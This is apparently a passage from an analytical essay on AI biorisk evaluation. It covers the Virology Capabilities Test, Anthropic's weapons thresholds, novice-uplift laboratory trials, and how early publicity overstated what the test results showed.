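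Small differences between models' scores don't mean much either. In 2026 Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to work with newer models' settings. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic says it doesn't consider these deviations meaningful differences in capability. Before the update, Mowshowitz had asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology. The filters evidently don't follow the VCT ranking. Anthropic's explanation, as he reports it, was that Opus 5 is weaker in other ways. For example, it wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges the scope of tasks.

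The test is still useful for comparing companies. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card, as quoted by TakeOverBench, describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

Anthropic is more critical of the screening evaluation, which it intends to drop. It is increasingly concerned that the results don't meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't function. For known weapons as a whole, Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

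### What has taken its place

The decisions still open concern new weapons, and for those Anthropic relies mostly on evidence from people working with the model. A model reaches this second threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

For Mythos 5.1, biological and chemical specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (what a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. The raters were few and disagreed widely, so any average is a rough guide at best. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

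In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with generalists, but graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't measure uplift the way a controlled trial would.

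Anthropic's most relevant finding for novices was that users who didn't know how to challenge the model's recommendations carried its errors forward, while users who did caught more of them. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. The VCT involves no user, so it can't measure either problem.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Its summary cites no virology score for either judgement. Instead, it says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical evaluations, and that it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. Those weaknesses were a lack of original ideas, poor strategic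 judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. As a precaution, Anthropic again applied the expanded biology safeguards it had given Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, without claiming that Opus 5.5 had reached the second threshold.

That line has also moved. In 2025 Anthropic's equivalent threshold was substantial uplift to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In June 2026 the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. The September wording, about replacing rare specialists, looks harder to meet, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it.

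The same question came up with Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't reach the second threshold and quotes Anthropic's report that no team's plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz asks what number would have met the threshold. Anthropic hasn't given one, so outsiders can't tell whether another near-doubling would change its decision.

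## How were the results publicized?

The large AI companies saw the VCT results months before the public did. SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and TIME announced them within days of each other in late April 2025. All three were describing how many written troubleshooting questions models and virologists had answered correctly, but their accounts would have given readers quite different ideas of what had happened.

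### The VCT in April 2025

SecureBio made the narrowest claim. In its post, it cautioned that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se" and raised the objection that someone who can ask such detailed questions must already know a good deal. SecureBio accepted this "to some degree", but argued that tutorials, manuals and AI models can take a beginner to the point where they would need an expert.

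SecureBio had no evidence for that step yet, and promised that studies in real laboratories would follow soon. When Active Site ran such a study, more than four in five novices failed to assemble DNA, whether or not they had a model. DNA assembly is a general technique that comes well before the problems in the VCT.

The Center for AI Safety, which worked on the test with SecureBio, wrote in its newsletter that the results "suggest that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge". The words "suggest" and "knowledge" are fair, but the newsletter left out SecureBio's caveat about hazard and didn't discuss whether a beginner could use the advice. It also reported that xAI had "added new safeguards" because of the paper, although xAI had written in its framework only that it would "potentially utilize" them.

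The strongest claims came from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director and one of the people behind the test. In AI Frontiers, he and Laura Hiscott wrote that publicly available models "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that the risk depends on how many people have the skills to make a weapon, how many of those want to, and how much harm the weapon would do. They estimated that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have the skills, and that hundreds of millions of people could now get them from a model.

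This argument doesn't require every user to become a virologist. Suppose there are 300 virologists and 300 million users. The skilled group would become ten times as large if about 2,700 users, or one in 110,000, became capable. But 300 is a low starting figure. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that 30,000 people have the skills and materials, and a tenfold increase from there would take 270,000 users, or about one in 1,100. We can't tell from the VCT whether the real share is near either number, because no untrained person took part. The specialists who estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic expected a large increase, but less than an order of magnitude: about fivefold if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists.

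Hendrycks and Hiscott included the caveat that a freely available model could not yet create and release a lethal virus on its own for a user with no expertise. That rules out an extreme case, but it doesn't address the disputed one, in which a person does the work and the model advises.

TIME ran Chow's exclusive under the headline "AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears", though no model had done anything in a laboratory. Editors often write headlines, but the article itself also said that models outperformed virologists at "problem-solving in wet labs". Chow added that, until then, no major study had examined whether models could "actually conduct virology lab work", which implies that this one had. He hedged by asking what would follow if models were "indeed as capable in wet lab settings as the study finds". This allows that the finding might be wrong, but the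 test had produced no finding about wet labs.

The people he quoted were mostly more careful. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who worked on the test, said the results made him a "little nervous". He explained that the questions describe a failed experiment and ask for the most likely problem, so an attentive reader could tell that the test was a written one. He also said that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because the people involved "didn't have access to the right level of expertise", so it seemed "worthwhile to be cautious". History only partly supports this, since Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and still failed to carry out a deadly biological attack.

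Hendrycks told Chow that models were now getting "a concerning amount of practical knowledge", a milder claim than the one in his own article. He added that companies that still lacked good safeguards in six months would be "reckless".

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the boldest prediction in the article. He said that "a lot more people in the world with a lot less training" would be able to handle and manipulate viruses. He also expected models to help scientists in countries that lack such expertise. In Active Site's trial, the closest thing so far to a test of his prediction, 18% of novices with models produced a harmless virus, compared with 12% of those without. That gap could easily be due to chance. Chow did not quote anyone who doubted that the scores would carry over to the laboratory.

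### How the claims spread

eWeek, a technology news site, reported that AI had outperformed virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks" and reused Hendrycks's quotations from TIME. It also mistook the test's design goals, such as that each question should be important and validated, for separate categories of question. On one point it was more precise than TIME, describing the virologists as people who had a doctorate or were working on one. Chow had called them "PhD-level".

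*AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor labels the VCT result a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, in which harm has already occurred. An AI system wrote the reasoning from a news article, and the OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views. The entry therefore adds no evidence, and it would be wrong to cite it as the OECD's judgement. Still, its summary describes models beating virologists in "troubleshooting tests", which is more accurate than TIME's headline.

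In May 2025, Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* described o3 as "performing twice as well as expert virologists" on the VCT's text questions. Its score was about twice theirs, but much of that ratio comes from the all-or-nothing scoring.

According to the published summary of Cai's talk, SecureBio's team had checked AI-written protocols in laboratories, "confirming these capabilities translate to real-world applications". If trained staff did the checking, as seems likely, that is good evidence that the protocols work, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them.

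| Who | What the researchers measured | What the account claimed | Was the step argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Agreement with a few virologists' consensus | Models can give expert-level troubleshooting advice | Argued, including a reply on novices that it had not yet tested |
| Center for AI Safety | Scores on written questions | AI has passed experts in practical virology knowledge | Argued from how the virologists wrote and checked the questions |
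| AI Frontiers | Models' rank among virologists | Models raise biorisk "by orders of magnitude" | Partly argued, but assumed that users gain a model's skills |
| Chow | Written answers about experiments | Models beat virologists in the lab | Assumed |
| eWeek | Written answers about experiments | Models beat virologists at laboratory tasks | Assumed |
| OECD | Nothing new, since it relied on a news article | Harm is plausible | Assumed, by an AI system |
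| Justen | Scores on text questions | o3 performs "twice as well" as virologists | Assumed that ability rises in proportion to the score |

### Two results in eight days

On 18 February 2026, Hong and colleagues released the paper on Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. On 26 February, Zhang and colleagues reported a large gain on written tasks. Someone who read only one of the papers could have been reassured or alarmed, depending on which one it was.

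Zhang and colleagues wrote that models "may be materially lowering" one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for expertise and tacit technical knowledge. They cautioned that their study covered only digital tasks and that how the results carry over to a physical laboratory was "an urgent open question". Active Site had published the largest trial on that question eight days earlier.

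They were less careful about safeguards, writing that current techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use "in realistic situations". Their evidence was that most of their participants, who were answering test questions for an hourly wage, hadn't mentioned any trouble with refusals.

Scale AI, where several members of the team worked, opened its announcement with "Years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". This is true if "approximated" means getting a similar score on a set of questions. A biology degree also teaches people to do experiments, which nobody did in the study.

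The paper's abstract also mistakenly presents its odds ratio of 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a University of Virginia author's post comparing the two trials, repeated the error with the phrase "roughly 4x more accurate".

Active Site wrote about its own trial more cautiously. It compared the gap between test scores and laboratory work to the gap between memorizing a driver's manual and driving. It explained that because so few people finished, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". It concluded only that there probably wasn't a large effect.

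In its post, Active Site reported completion rates of 5% with models and 7% without, then immediately gave its best estimate of uplift as between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the later analysis that pooled all five tasks, and the completion rates alone give a much wider one. A reader can't tell from the post why the estimate leans towards a benefit when the group with models did slightly worse.

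| Who | What the researchers measured | What the account claimed | Was the step argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices' answers to written and coding tasks | Models "may be" lowering a barrier to weapons | Argued, with laboratory work left open |
| Scale AI | The same answers | Hours with a model can approximate years of study | Assumed that similar scores mean similar learning |
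| Hong and colleagues | Novices who finished three laboratory tasks | Models "did not substantially increase" completion | Argued, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling |
| Active Site | The same laboratory tasks | No significant advantage, but a positive trend | Argued, with wide margins of error |

### Did the laboratory result become "AI does not help"?

The same mistake had appeared in 2024, when a forum post about OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks. The body of the post correctly explained that the trial was too small to detect small effects and that GPT-4's safeguards had probably held the students back, but anyone who read only the title would have drawn a conclusion the trial didn't support.

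The main accounts of the 2026 trial mostly avoided this. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two February studies as complementary, one about physical work and the other about knowledge and reasoning. It concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. However, it wrongly describes the laboratory trial's 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", when the estimate refers to success on a typical task.

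The post's most useful addition is a case that neither trial covered, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The author argues that this would largely remove the barriers that stopped Active Site's novices. That may be right about manual skill, but many of those novices had also planned the DNA assembly wrongly, and an automated laboratory would still carry out a bad plan.

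Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, published his own interpretation on METR's site a day after the paper came out. He wrote that the trial suggests the current risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had inferred from the benchmarks. But he thought it would be a mistake to let such trials replace all other safety testing, and called their results, at most, "first among equals".

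The trial may also have brought experts closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the results. But the forecasters saw each other's estimates at the same time, and people often move towards the average when they learn what others think, so the trial may explain only part of the narrowing.

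The Economist's May 2026 article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted, is a good example of reporting both results. It reports that virologists scored 22% on the VCT and novices with models scored 28%, then describes Active Site's trial, in which four people finished with models and five without. It quotes Joe Torres, who thinks the trial should temper concerns about people with no scientific background, and later includes Righetti's warning against dismissing the fact that any novices at all were able to make a virus in the study. The article also lists what no published experiment has covered, including real pathogens and larger-scale production.

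The article doesn't mention that the trial was too small to detect a doubling, or that the group with models did better on four of the five tasks, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the models were no use. It also compares the novices' 28% with the experts' 22% without explaining that the novices had at least three times as long per question. It calls the study the first randomized trial of its kind in a laboratory, while Hong and colleagues claim only that it was the largest and longest.

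The earlier claims continued to appear in news coverage after the laboratory result was published. In June 2026, four months after the trial came out, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported on an open letter asking Congress to require checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Its signers included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The letter described "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode. The article's evidence was that models outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, a test that doesn't involve amateurs. The case for checking DNA orders doesn't depend on the headline being true, since scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA.

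In November a Hindustan Times article on AI and biology quoted the opening sentence of the Zhang study's abstract, where Zhang and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear" whether models help novices. They were introducing the question they went on to answer, at least for work on a computer.

### Publishing before proof

The best defence of announcing the VCT early is that safeguards take time to build. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, a company has to decide which questions a model should refuse, collect examples to train it on, build filters with experts' help, and then test and adjust them across all its products. This can take months, during which the model is already in use.

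Righetti makes much the same argument, although his trial found no significant gain. He thinks companies should prepare and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because early use lets developers reduce the number of harmless questions the filters block. The argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, because their makers can't add protections after release. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, was already available in April 2025. It scored 38.6% in eWeek's list, second only to o3, although that score probably covers only the text questions because the model can't read images.

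Complete proof may also be impossible to get. The Economist's article points out that making parts of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the international treaty banning such weapons.

The private warning seems to have worked reasonably well. SecureBio and its partners gave the companies time to respond, and Anthropic and xAI both referred to the results before they were public. OpenAI released o3 with biological safeguards, although it may have been preparing them anyway. Publication was more useful for reaching everyone else. Inglesby told Chow that the most responsible companies were spending time and money on safety while others didn't have to, and he wanted a law requiring new models to be evaluated. Legislators are unlikely to pass such a law if only companies have seen the results.

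Zhang and colleagues considered the risk that publishing might attract people who want to cause harm by telling them that models can help. They decided that hiding the evidence would make it harder to prepare, so they published but left out operational details. SecureBio had likewise kept the most hazardous material out of its test. These precautions covered information that could do direct harm, but some of the publicity still described the test's results carelessly.

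The publicity can be criticized for presenting a test score as a demonstrated threat. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, "We have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk", and soon afterwards that safety work should not wait "until the threat is proven". The second statement is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, so the first was unnecessary. Anyone who believed the first statement in April 2025 had reason to feel misled ten months later, when novices with models finished no more often than novices without them, and may be slower to believe the next warning.

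SecureBio, which made the narrowest claim, and Hendrycks, who made the broadest, both wanted companies to keep anonymous users from getting expert help with the most dangerous methods while allowing it for legitimate researchers. Their recommendation therefore didn't depend on the broader claim, which mainly makes the change look more urgent. Righetti distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when it must have them working reliably. The VCT was a good enough reason to start, but whether models already in public use needed safeguards at once depended on how much they helped people, which the test hadn't measured.

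By November 2026, Reflection AI had published a more precise description, writing that the VCT measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The company had its own model to defend and benefits from this narrower description, but the description is correct and short enough to have been included in any of the April 2025 accounts.
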